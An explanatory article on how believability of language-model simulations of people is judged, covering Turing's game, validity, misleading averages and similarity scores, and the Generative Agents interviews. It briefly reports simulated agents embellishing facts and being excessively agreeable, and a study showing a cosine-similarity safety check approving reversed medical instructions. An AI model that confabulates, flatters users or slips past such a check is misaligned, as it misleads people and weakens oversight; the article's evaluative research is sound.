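# Judging whether simulated human behaviour is believable: Turing-style tests, interviews and the limits of simple statistics

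## What it means to call simulated behaviour believable

Believability is the degree to which an observer accepts behaviour as something a person, or a particular character, would do. It matters wherever a program plays the part of a human. Game designers want townspeople who seem to have lives of their own, and trainers want a simulated patient or angry colleague for students to practise on. More ambitiously, social scientists want artificial populations on which to try out theories or policies. Many of these programs now run on large language models. A common way to test one is to show its behaviour to a judge and ask whether it is believable. The judge may be an expert, a paid crowd-worker, the researcher who built the program or, in some studies, another language model.

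A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. To make it act as a person, a developer writes a description of a character, called a persona, and prompts the model for what the character does next. This is enough for a single moment but not for a simulated week, because the model has no record of what happened to the character on Monday unless it is given one. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential solution, built for a small virtual town. Each simulated agent starts with one paragraph about its occupation and relationships, and a running log in plain English stores what it observes and does. At each step, the program ranks the log's entries by how recent, important and relevant they are, then includes the highest-ranked entries in a prompt for the next action. Now and then it also prompts the model for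 general conclusions from the log and a plan for the day, and adds both to the log. If breakfast is burning, the next prompt includes that fact, and a likely continuation is that the character turns off the stove. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that verbs such as "remembers" and "decides" are shorthand when applied to these agents and imply no genuine agency.

Agent-based modelling long predates simulations built on language models. The researcher programs individuals, lets them interact and watches what patterns result. Simulated birds that respond only to their neighbours will form a flock with no leader, and in the early 1970s Thomas Schelling used the same approach to study how neighbourhoods segregate. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe two complaints that kept the method at the margins of social science.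 The agents were crude rule-followers, and modellers seldom tied the rules to data. Language models seem to answer the first complaint, since agents that converse and argue look far more like people, but the tie to data is still missing. Even a model that reproduces an overall pattern offers only a possible explanation of it, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

### From cartoon characters to simulated people

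"Believable" came into computing from the arts. The Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston opened their 1981 book on the craft by praising "drawings that appear to think and make decisions and act of their own volition". Joseph Bates, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted the idea in *The role of emotion in believable agents* (1994). A believable character in this sense has to give an illusion of life, so that the audience can suspend disbelief, but it need not be honest or reliable. Bates held that well-timed and clearly expressed emotion was central to this illusion.

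A character can be believable without being realistic. Mateas (1999), a member of the same research group, gave Bugs Bunny as an example in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*. The group drew its requirements from what animators and playwrights had written about their work: a personality that shows in everything the character does, emotions, drives of its own, change over time, and relationships that develop. Builders of interactive characters also had to supply abilities that a human actor already has, such as pursuing several goals at once and reacting quickly. The group did not require competence, so a character could be stupid as long as it was stupid in its own way. Mateas held that the audience was the final judge of a character, and that an evaluation of characters made no sense without it.

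That is surely right for cartoons, because there is no fact about what Bugs Bunny would do beyond what his makers and viewers accept. A simulated voter or patient, however, stands for real voters or patients, and a simulation can get those wrong and still satisfy its audience. The 2023 work on generative agents borrowed the Disney sense of "believable", yet its list of possible uses ran from game characters, which an audience can judge, to tests of social science theories, whose truth an audience cannot settle.

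In *Believability vs. Accuracy*, a lecture to Stanford students, Park (2024) separated the two aims. Accuracy is the degree to which simulated behaviour matches what real people did or will do. Park treats an accurate simulation as a prediction, which researchers can test by checking whether it reproduces records of real behaviour (the "ground truth"). This is hard in practice. For an individual, it is unclear which of countless behaviours to compare, and people are inconsistent. Groups have complex dynamics that some researchers think nobody can predict. For whole populations, the ground truth is sometimes missing, and where a simulation replicates a published study, the language model may have memorised the result. In autumn 2024, Park judged that researchers could evaluate simulations of populations, that it was not yet clear whether they could do so for individuals, and that groups were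 the main open question.

The lecture's last point was that a more accurate simulation is not necessarily more believable. A program that only predicts which brand of coffee each of ten thousand shoppers will buy could be accurate to within a percentage point without giving any illusion of life. A shopkeeper in a game, meanwhile, can charm players without resembling any real shopkeeper. Park left open whether accurate simulation needs anything like emotion.

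### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test by human judgement comes from Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, the usual term for a judge who also asks the questions. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must work out which is the man. Answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't recognise the players by voice. The man tries to cause a wrong identification. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, though the man can also claim to be the truthful one.

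Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", and philosophers have disputed the substitution ever since. Because the question is comparative, the machine's score can be interpreted only alongside that of a human impostor who played under the same rules. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often quote this prediction without the comparison.

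In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds and types 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Because the game rewards resemblance to people, including their faults, a slow, wrong answer may be better than a fast, correct one for a player who wants to pass as human. Turing also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

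### Valid for what?

Engineers who simulate systems such as factories and fire departments use two terms that also apply well to simulated human behaviour. Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, says a model has face validity if people who know the system think the model or its behaviour looks reasonable. Operational validity is stricter, requiring the model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose across the whole range of conditions in which people intend to use it.

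Because validity is tied to a purpose, a model that has to answer three questions needs a separate check on each. A model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, so good results under many conditions do not guarantee good results everywhere. Sargent also wants modellers to set the accuracy they require before they build the model or very early on, which removes the temptation to accept whatever accuracy it achieves. Validity differs from credibility, which is users' confidence in a model, because users can be very confident in an invalid model.

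Face validity in this sense depends on the informant's knowledge. A fire chief can tell whether a simulated fire department behaves oddly. Crowd-workers all know something about people, but that doesn't make them experts on every simulated person, and few know how a Minnesota dairy farmer talks about milk prices. Sargent notes that even an expert watching an animated display usually sees only a short stretch of simulated time, so some behaviour may never come up.

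Checks can also be classed as subjective or objective, and as external or internal. A subjective check relies on somebody's impression or argument, while an objective one applies a mathematical procedure or a statistical test. An external check uses something from outside the model, such as human judges or survey data, while an internal check uses only the model's own behaviour. A Turing-style test is any test in which a judge tries to tell machine behaviour from human behaviour. It is external and subjective, even when researchers analyse the judges' answers statistically, because those answers are still impressions. Varying the model's settings and measuring how much the results change is an internal and objective check.

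### Three claims that one judgement may have to support

When a judge reads a conversation with a simulated nurse and finds it believable, this may mean that the agent passes as some human being, so that nobody would pick it out from a group of real people. If the agent represents an actual nurse, its makers may want to claim that it would say what she would say. Social scientists usually need to claim that a thousand such agents would behave as the population of nurses would, with the right spread of opinions and the right reaction to a pay cut.

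To show that an agent passes as human, a researcher needs judges and real people for them to assess under the same conditions. Showing that it passes as a particular nurse requires that nurse, or at least good records of her. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, the preprint of their review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) stress how often this step is missing. An agent may act consistently with its description and still act differently from the person described. Finding out would take surveys or experiments with that person, or the traces she leaves online, and collecting these raises ethical problems. If the persona is invented, researchers can only check whether the behaviour fits the description, which is the older sense of believability that applies to fictional characters such as Bugs Bunny.

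A judge who meets agents one at a time cannot assess the claim about the population. A thousand simulated voters might each be convincing yet all vote the same way, and nothing in any single conversation would look wrong. Conversely, a simulation could match an election result exactly even if none of its agents would pass as a real person.

### How simulation studies check themselves

To learn which checks researchers use, Larooij and Törnberg searched the bibliographic database Scopus on 27 March 2025. They found 209 papers, screened them, and followed up the reference lists of those that passed. They kept 35 papers that aim to simulate human social behaviour using several interacting agents run by language models. They sort the checks in these papers into five kinds and separate main methods from supporting ones. The table splits comparison with earlier models in two, as their counts do.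 Some papers have more than one main method.

| Kind of check | Example | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or model judges (subjective) | Crowd-workers try to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones | 12 papers | 2 papers |
| Well-known social patterns (subjective) | Agents stay at home in a simulated epidemic, much as people did during COVID-19 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier models, by argument (subjective) | Researchers set the agents' answers beside those of an older system | 1 | 3 |
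| Earlier models, by measurement (objective) | Researchers score a new simulation against a conventional agent-based model | 1 | 2 |
| Human data (objective) | Researchers compare simulated purchases with real ones that they had held back | 12 | 4 |
| Internal consistency (objective) | Researchers change the prompts and see whether the results shift as expected | 1 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 35 papers use only subjective checks, and 22, including those 15, use no other kind as a main method. So in well over half of these papers, the main evidence that the simulated people resemble real ones is that someone found them plausible.

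These counts need some care. One person did all the coding, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation, and "subjective" covers more than panels of judges. Only 14 papers used judges. The larger group compared results with patterns that social scientists already know, and some of those comparisons only require counting. One of the fifteen papers, for example, checked for the "friendship paradox", the fact that most people have fewer friends than their friends do. But descriptions of known patterns are probably in the language model's training data, so the simulation may just be reproducing those descriptions. The review also required agents to interact, so it left out work that simulates real individuals one by one from interviews and surveys, where one would expect the most direct comparisons between an agent and the person it simulates.

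Still, the main complaint holds despite these reservations, because it applies to objective checks too. Larooij and Törnberg say a good check should address what the model is for, draw on human data or on experimental benchmarks registered in advance, and hold up over repeated runs. According to the preprint, most of the papers report a single run, although a language model can give a different output each time. Many checks also fail to address the model's purpose. Researchers typically simulate a social media platform to learn how its algorithms affect users, then test whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Even a perfect match in style doesn't help answer that question unless the algorithm responds to writing style. The relevant evidence would be about when users share a post, whom they follow, and how they react to what the platform shows them.

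## What counts, averages and similarity scores miss

Objective checks usually rely on aggregate statistics, such as a mean or a share, which summarise many acts or people. A simulation can match these statistics exactly even when the behaviour that produced them is absurd.

### Three lunches and a hundred coins

Counts and averages can match human behaviour even when the order and spacing of acts are wrong. Park and colleagues report an example from the virtual town they built. When they gave the language model only the time of day and the background of Klaus Mueller, a student in the town, and asked what he should do now, he ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. Suppose that each lunch lasts 30 minutes and that real people eat three meals a day of 30 minutes on average. Klaus then matches real people on the number of meals, their average length and the total of 90 minutes.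 Each lunch is also plausible on its own, since students do eat at all three times. When the prompt included the program's daily plan, Klaus had one lunch, worked in the library from 1:00 and took a walk at 3:00.

An overall percentage doesn't show whether individuals keep to their answers. Suppose 100 people answer the same yes-or-no question in two rounds. In one population, 50 people say yes both times and 50 say no both times. In another, everyone tosses a coin in each round. Both populations give 50 per cent yes, apart from a few points of chance variation among the coin-tossers. But nobody in the steady population changes their answer, while about half the coin-tossers do. After ten rounds, each steady person has said yes either ten times or never, whereas about 98 in 100 coin-tossers have said it between two and eight times. This difference matters when simulating a campaign, because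 steady opponents have to be won over, while coin-tossers have no opinion to change.

Averages also hide rare events. If office staff work eight hours a day but miss one day in twenty, they average 7.6 hours. A simulated office where everyone works exactly 7.6 hours every day has the same mean but no absences, so it would be useless for planning sick cover.

### Reactions that ignore the context

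People's behaviour also depends on what has just happened to them. Developers who test chatbots often use a language model to play the user, and *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) checked whether such simulated users react to the chatbot as real ones do. Huang took moments from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, when the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed the user's own position. Huang then compared the real user's next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same point. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulator, built on a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of challenges and the same share of endorsements.

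Huang's statistic takes the effect of being challenged on the simulator's pushback and subtracts the same effect among real users. Being challenged raised pushback by 12 percentage points among real users and did not raise it in the simulator, so the gap is minus 12 points. A simulator that was too argumentative by the same amount everywhere would have a gap of zero, so the statistic measures sensitivity to context separately from the general level of pushback. A simulator built on Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far more often than people did, but it was sensitive to context, pushing back after 43.4 per cent of challenges and 23.6 per cent of endorsements. When Huang showed the main simulator examples of real replies, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to the human rate, which would look like an improvement on its own, but its sensitivity stayed at about zero.

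The simulator's behaviour looks stranger in the conversations than in the percentages. In one, a user argues that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agrees. The real user then repeats the argument, but the simulator, playing the same user, objects that it is wrong. The simulator disputed the chatbot's endorsements more often when they were mistaken, objecting to 58 per cent of those a model judge rated incorrect and 16 per cent of those it rated correct. Real users disputed 12 and 7 per cent respectively.

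The size of the stance gap depends on how pushback is defined. After a challenge, the simulator often restated its request with a phrase like "I meant ...", which Huang did not count as pushback. Counting all such replies eliminates the gap, and counting between a third and a half of them leaves 5 to 8 points. Language models also did the labelling, and with one of two alternative judges the gap was near zero. The dependence on correctness is firmer, since it held under every definition of pushback that Huang tried.

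### Students and language models in the same game

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made the fullest comparison of this kind in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, where simulated agents replayed an experiment originally run with people. The human players were 1,229 final-year students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón (*Gender Differences in Cooperation*).

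The game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chose to cooperate or defect in each round and played that action against all their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting against any single neighbour therefore never earned less than cooperating, although two cooperators did better than two defectors. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other connected 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the connections changed every round. Cooperation among the students fell from about 60 per cent to a fairly steady 35 per cent on both fixed networks, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016).

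Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues kept the networks, payoffs and instructions but replaced each player with a language model. In the prompt, they told the agents that their neighbours were human and that their goal was to maximise their own earnings. They called the actions "green" and "brown" so the model would be less likely to recognise a textbook game. From the second round on, the prompt also listed what each neighbour had chosen and earned. The researchers tried nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. Cooperation varied so much between models that the choice of model was itself a major assumption. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average level of cooperation was closest to the students'.

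As a group, the agents behaved only roughly like the students. In both cases cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. But on the lattice the simulated curve typically missed the human one by about 10 percentage points. The two curves correlated at 0.61, while their changes from round to round correlated at only 0.28. Some of the agreement also comes from selection, since the researchers had picked the best of nine models on this same measure.

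Individual players differed more. The table gives the mean share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets. It also shows how often players repeated their choice from the previous round.

| Network | Cooperation, students | Cooperation, agents | Repeated choice, students | Repeated choice, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) | 64.0% | 57.9% |
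| Varied number of neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) | 62.0% | 60.4% |
| Lattice, connections changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) | 72.4% | 61.0% |
| Varied, connections changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) | 69.3% | 57.8% |

On the lattice, students varied widely in how often they cooperated, while the agents' cooperation rates clustered around 30%. The agents varied almost as much as people did only on the fixed network where some had more neighbours than others, perhaps because the prompts there differed more from agent to agent.

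A coin weighted to come up "cooperate" 29.1 per cent of the time would repeat its last result 58.7 per cent of the time (0.291² + 0.709²). The lattice agents repeated their last choice 57.9 per cent of the time, so they were no steadier than the coin. The students repeated theirs 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for a coin weighted to their average. Some of that excess arises because some students cooperated more often than others, which raises the repeat rate just as steadiness within a person does.

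Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then looked at the decision rule, which is how a player's probability of cooperating depended on the share of neighbours who had just cooperated and on the player's own last move. The students' rule was close to two straight lines, one for players who had just cooperated and one for those who had just defected. For agents on the lattice who had just cooperated, the probabilities differed from the students' by 39 percentage points on average. For those who had just defected, the average difference was 22 points, and the slope ran in the opposite direction from the students'. Twenty repeat runs gave nearly the same curves.

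Perhaps the most telling result is that, on the lattice, replacing 60 per cent of the agents with players who chose at random halved the error in the group's curve, from 9.8 to 4.9 points. It also cut the mismatch in how cooperation was distributed across players by more than half. This is probably because the agents cooperated too rarely and too uniformly, and players who cooperate half the time raise the average and widen the spread. A researcher who tuned the simulation to the group's curve would therefore end up with a population made mostly of random players, even though choosing at random does not make a simulated student more human.

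Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues allow that a forecast of total cooperation under almost the same conditions might still be reliable. A prediction of what happens when neighbours start behaving differently would not be, because it depends directly on the decision rule. The study used only one game, one group of Spanish teenagers and open models that are no longer among the best, so newer models may do better. Changing the personas or the model's randomness settings made little difference, and a Qwen model also produced too narrow a spread.

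### How similarity scores work, and how they fail

When the behaviour is text, researchers often score how similar it is to something a person wrote. The older scores count shared words. BLEU, designed for machine translation, takes every run of one to four words in the new text and calculates, for each length, what share also occurs in a human reference text. It then combines the four shares and lowers the score if the text is too short. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with a common stem as matches.

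*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". "People like visiting places abroad" shares two of its five words with the reference, while "consumers prefer imported cars" shares only one of its four. BLEU and METEOR therefore score the first sentence higher, even though the second means the same thing as the reference.

Embeddings were meant to solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, that a program assigns to a word or a text so that items used in similar ways get arrows pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

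$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity compares two texts by representing each as a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Simple versions get a sentence's arrow by averaging the arrows of its words. BERTScore instead gives each word an arrow that depends on the words around it, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. It agreed better with human ratings of translations than older scores did.

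Unlike a translation, which has a meaning to preserve, a conversation can go several ways. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a film. The other person refused and wanted to do something active. A program instead replied with an eager yes and mentioned a new film about Turing. Both replies are good, but the program's gets a BLEU score of 0. A better embedding would not help much, since yes and no differ in meaning. The problem is treating the one reply that somebody happened to give as the correct one.

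Embedding scores mostly measure whether a reply is on topic, so poor replies can score well. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a Twitter user who has never felt so sad offers to tell the story, and the proposed reply includes the words "just so happy for you". Human raters gave the reply a low score, but its embedding scores were high. Liu and colleagues suspect that the high scores came from the common word "i" and the closeness of "happy" to "welcome", which occurred in the real reply.

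To see how often this happens, they asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5 and kept the ratings of 23. On casual Twitter conversations, the best score, a version of BLEU, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, and the embedding scores reached about 0.2. On technical support conversations, they could not distinguish any score's correlation from zero. The ratings from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of about 0.95. Newer embeddings have a version of the same problem, although the systems and embeddings of 2016 were crude by current standards.

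*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a safety check that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and the two sentences scored 0.96. The check caught none of the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. Reversing an instruction usually takes only a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of the words, so a score that follows wording can rank the reversal higher. Similarly, a simulated voter who says she would never support a candidate might score as a near-perfect match for a real voter who says she always would. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which rests mainly on topic and leaves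 out negation.

Embeddings sometimes contain information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer in 79 to 90 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. A single cut-off failed when applied to texts with very different amounts of shared wording. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type.

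Similarity scores also fail to show how much of a real community a simulation leaves out. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with posts from Voat, a site similar to Reddit, by matching each simulated text to the most similar real one. Over 30 runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 for posts and 0.57 for comments, which by the paper's calibration means that the matched texts are on related topics. On a map of the comments from the best-matching run, however, the simulated comments sat in tight clusters around the edges of the real ones. Such maps distort distances, so this only hints that the simulation missed part of the real discussion, but the similarity score could not have shown this at all. A simulation that wrote one typical comment a thousand times would score very well, because the score does not fall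 when parts of the real forum are missing from the simulation.

### Finer statistics, and who thinks of them

A statistician could fairly reply that these are all faults of crude summaries. Statistics on sequences, combinations of variables and individuals recover much of what a mean leaves out. Measuring the time between meals immediately shows that Klaus's behaviour is unrealistic, and cross-tabulating each person's answers in consecutive rounds reveals the problem with the coins. Huang found the missing sensitivity to context by computing two rates where others might have computed one, and it was possible to discover that the Prisoner's Dilemma agents were too alike without watching a single round.

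Modellers also have a long-standing answer to equifinality, where different individual rules produce the same group pattern. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, recall pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a simulation to reproduce several patterns at once, at different levels and scales. The coin-tossers in the cooperation study show why this helps. On the lattice, the best-fitting share of random players is 60 per cent for the group's curve, 50 per cent for the spread between players, 30 per cent for the frequency of repeated choices and 90 per cent for the decision rule after cooperating. A researcher with only one of these measures could tune the mixture to fit it and conclude that the model was right, but the disagreement between the four is a sign that the mechanism is wrong.

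Taillandier and colleagues also propose replacing the agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice as often as the originals did. If the group's behaviour stays the same, the original agents' conversations do not help explain it. The researchers have not yet run this test, but it would take little effort and would suit many published simulations.

It is hard to know which statistics to compute. A record of 50 yes-or-no acts can take 2⁵⁰ forms, about a million billion, so no sample of real people could show how common each one is. The analyst has to pick a few features in advance, and is unlikely to include "minutes since the last lunch" before someone has seen Klaus eat three lunches. Classifiers trained to separate human from machine text ease this problem, but they need many examples of both.

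An observer without a checklist can draw on everything they know about people, including facts too obvious to write down, such as that people who have just eaten lunch don't usually want another. Reading the conversations also turned up the oddest fault in Huang's study, though the reader was a language model. In 10 of the 20 conversations where the simulator had disputed an endorsement, it corrected the claim it was supposed to believe, which no real user did. Once a fault like this has been identified, counting is the better tool, because an observer who has seen a simulated person eat lunch three times can't tell how often that happens, or how often real people do something equally odd. Watching a single player also wouldn't reveal that 625 of them are too much alike.

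## Interviewing the agents and ranking their answers

Researchers can question an agent that runs on a language model, whereas they can only watch simulated birds. For their 2023 evaluation, Park and colleagues interviewed the 25 agents in their virtual town, Smallville, and had 100 people rank the answers by believability.

### Twenty-five questions after two days

The simulation ran for two days of game time before the interviews, so each agent's log contained conversations, chance meetings and plans. The interview had 25 questions, five of each of five kinds. The answers in the table come from the agent Klaus Mueller, the student who ate three lunches when the program had no plan for his day.

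| Kind | Example | Klaus's answer, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Describe your typical weekday | Up at 7:00, library, lunch at the cafe, a walk, library again until about 6:00 |
| Memory | Who is running for the election? | Sam Moore is considering running for mayor |
| Plans | What will you be doing at 10pm today? | Probably studying for a research paper |
| Reactions | You need to cook dinner but your refrigerator is empty | Clean up first, as the sink is full of dirty dishes, then check the pantry, shop or order food |
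| Reflections | What would you get Ayesha Khan for her birthday? | Something that reflects shared interests, like a book |

Some of these questions make mistakes easier to catch than others. A memory question has a right answer in the log, which is sometimes "I don't know". Klaus's agent did not know who Kane Martinez was, which is correct if the two had never met. Reaction questions are harder to judge because they have no right answer in the log, and any capable language model can reply sensibly about an empty refrigerator without knowing anything about Klaus. Only a judge who searched the log could tell whether there were dirty dishes in the sink.

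Reflection questions require the general conclusions that the program draws from its log. Without access to these conclusions, the agent Maria Lopez could not suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang Schulz, despite many conversations with him. With access, it suggested something related to mathematical music composition.

For every question, Park and colleagues collected five answers: one from the full program, three from ablations (versions that had lost access to some or all of the log), and one from a crowdworker playing the character. All the versions answered after the same two days, which the full program had generated, so the comparison shows how much the log helps an agent answer questions. It does not show how differently an agent without a log would have spent those days, a difference Park and colleagues expect to be larger.

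The judges were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each judge watched a replay of one agent's two days and could read its whole log. The judge then saw one question of each kind with all five answers, and ranked the five sources from most to least believable. The task took about half an hour, which left little time to check the answers against the log.

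### From rankings to ratings

Park and colleagues converted the 100 rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to match players of similar strength on its gaming service, Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it in *TrueSkill* as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. TrueSkill assumes that each player has a skill level but performs above or below it in any one game, and that the best performance wins. After each game, the system raises its estimate of a player's skill if they did better than expected and lowers it if they did worse. In Smallville, the players were the five sources of answers, and each judge's ranking was a game.

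A rating consists of μ, the estimated skill, and σ, the uncertainty that remains about that estimate. A separate setting, β, fixes how much performance varies from game to game. The chance that source A ranks above source B is

$$P(A \text{ above } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50 per cent when the two ratings are equal. In Lee's software package *TrueSkill* (2018), players start with a μ of 25, and β is 25/6, or about 4.17. The percentages below assume these default settings. The five published ratings average 25.3, which fits a starting value of 25.

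| Source of the answers | Rating (μ) | Chance that the full program ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 29.89 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No access to the log | 21.21 | 93% |

Each part of the log thus made the answers more believable, but about three in ten judges would have preferred the version without reflections to the full program.

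Park and colleagues report that the full program beat the version without the log by 8.16 standard deviations. They divided the difference in ratings by σ, which is about 0.7 for every source and describes how precisely 100 rankings determine a rating. σ generally shrinks as more judges take part, so the effect size can grow while people's preferences stay the same. If σ were the spread among judges, practically nobody would have preferred the version without the log, whereas the ratings imply that about 7 in 100 would. Dividing by β instead gives about 2.1, which is still a large difference, although β is a setting that the user chooses and not a measurement of these judges.

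The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. The published ratings give an effect size of about 12.2 for the two versions that Park and colleagues name. The figure of 8.16 results from comparing the version without reflections with the version without the log.

Rankings are relative, so if all five answers to a question were unconvincing, one would still come first. The four versions of the program also ran on the same language model, so any habit of speech they all shared would not affect how they ranked against each other. Only the crowdworkers' answers allowed a comparison with human behaviour.

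### What beating the crowdworkers shows

Park and colleagues hired a different crowdworker for each of the 25 agents. Each worker watched the replay, inspected the log and wrote answers in the character's voice. The first author then checked that each worker's description of a typical weekday was in coherent sentences and in character, and had other workers replace four sets of answers.

The human-written answers set a low bar. A statistical test on the raw rankings found clear differences between every pair of sources except the crowdworkers and the program without the log, even though the crowdworkers could read everything that had happened to a character. That probably reflects the task and the effort it received more than any limit on human ability. The workers had to impersonate an invented person they had just met, while the program with the log automatically found the relevant entries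 for each question. Park and colleagues say that they wanted to check for basic competence and that expert writers might do better.

The full program gave more believable answers than casual role-players did. To show that it was as believable as a real person, the researchers would have needed people answering questions about two days of their own lives, and judges with a comparable record of those days. The judges also did not have to say which answers a human had written. They may have favoured complete, well-organised answers, even though few people talk that way.

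Klaus's published answers are also repetitive, which this design could easily hide. Six of the 25 mention gentrification in low-income communities, the topic of the research paper he is writing. He brings it up when asked to introduce himself, and again when asked about his occupation and his interests. Anyone reading the whole interview would notice the repetition, but a judge who saw one random question of each kind would meet the topic about once on average, and would probably think it made him more believable.

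### Tracing answers back to the log

A believable answer can be false, so Park and colleagues also checked some answers against the simulation's records. At the start, only Sam's agent had been told that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella's that she was planning a Valentine's Day party. After two days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Eight (32 per cent, up from 4 per cent) knew about Sam's candidacy, and thirteen (52 per cent) knew about the party. For every agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation where it had heard the news.

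They also asked each agent whether it knew each of the others, and counted two agents as acquainted if both said yes. Network density, the share of all possible pairs who are acquainted, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The 25 agents form 300 possible pairs, so the number of acquainted pairs grew from about 50 to 222. Of 453 responses about knowing another agent, 6 (1.3 per cent) had no basis in the log.

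This is stronger evidence than a judge's impression, but it covers only one kind of error. The researchers traced the answers that claimed knowledge, but an agent that fails to retrieve a memory will deny knowing about it. Rajiv Patel's agent, for example, said he hadn't been following the election closely, although the log showed that he had heard about Sam's candidacy. News may therefore have spread more widely than the interviews suggest. The density figure of 0.74 shows that the agents met and remembered one another, but it is little evidence that they did so at a human rate, because nobody knows how many pairs of real people in such a town would have become acquainted in two days.

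To find out what kinds of mistake the agents made, the first author labelled the interview answers sentence by sentence and grouped the labels into themes. The agents rarely made up a whole experience, but they did embellish. Isabella's agent correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko's agent described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, evidently because the language model's training data included text about the eighteenth-century economist. An agent could also retrieve only part of a memory. Tom's agent wasn't sure whether there was a Valentine's Day party, but was sure that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there.

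The simulation as a whole showed other faults, including excessive politeness. Mei greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him that it had been good talking to him as always. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions for her party, such as turning it into a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and later claimed a strong interest in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a language model follow requests helpfully. Some agents also walked into shops after closing time or entered a one-person bathroom that was already occupied. An interview is unlikely to reveal these errors, since the same agent might well give a sensible answer about what to do when the bathroom is occupied.

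### SimulateBench

Embellishment is hard to spot in a fluent answer, but researchers can test for it by asking about things the agent cannot know. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?*, did this with SimulateBench, a set of 8,400 multiple-choice questions about 65 characters from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*. The model received a character's profile, about sixteen times as long as a Smallville description, and answered in character. Every question offered the option that there was not enough information to answer it, which was correct for some questions.

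The results are dated, since the ten models tested are from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4, the best of them, answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly when playing one of the characters. On questions about relationships, it scored 97 per cent when the profile contained the answer and 6 per cent when it did not. Xiao and colleagues call such unsupported answers simulation hallucination. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5, playing Homer Simpson, said that he was a Christian, which his profile did not mention. This error is less serious than it seems, because Homer goes to church in the series and, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a model may know facts about a famous character from its training. Using a character invented for the test would avoid this problem.

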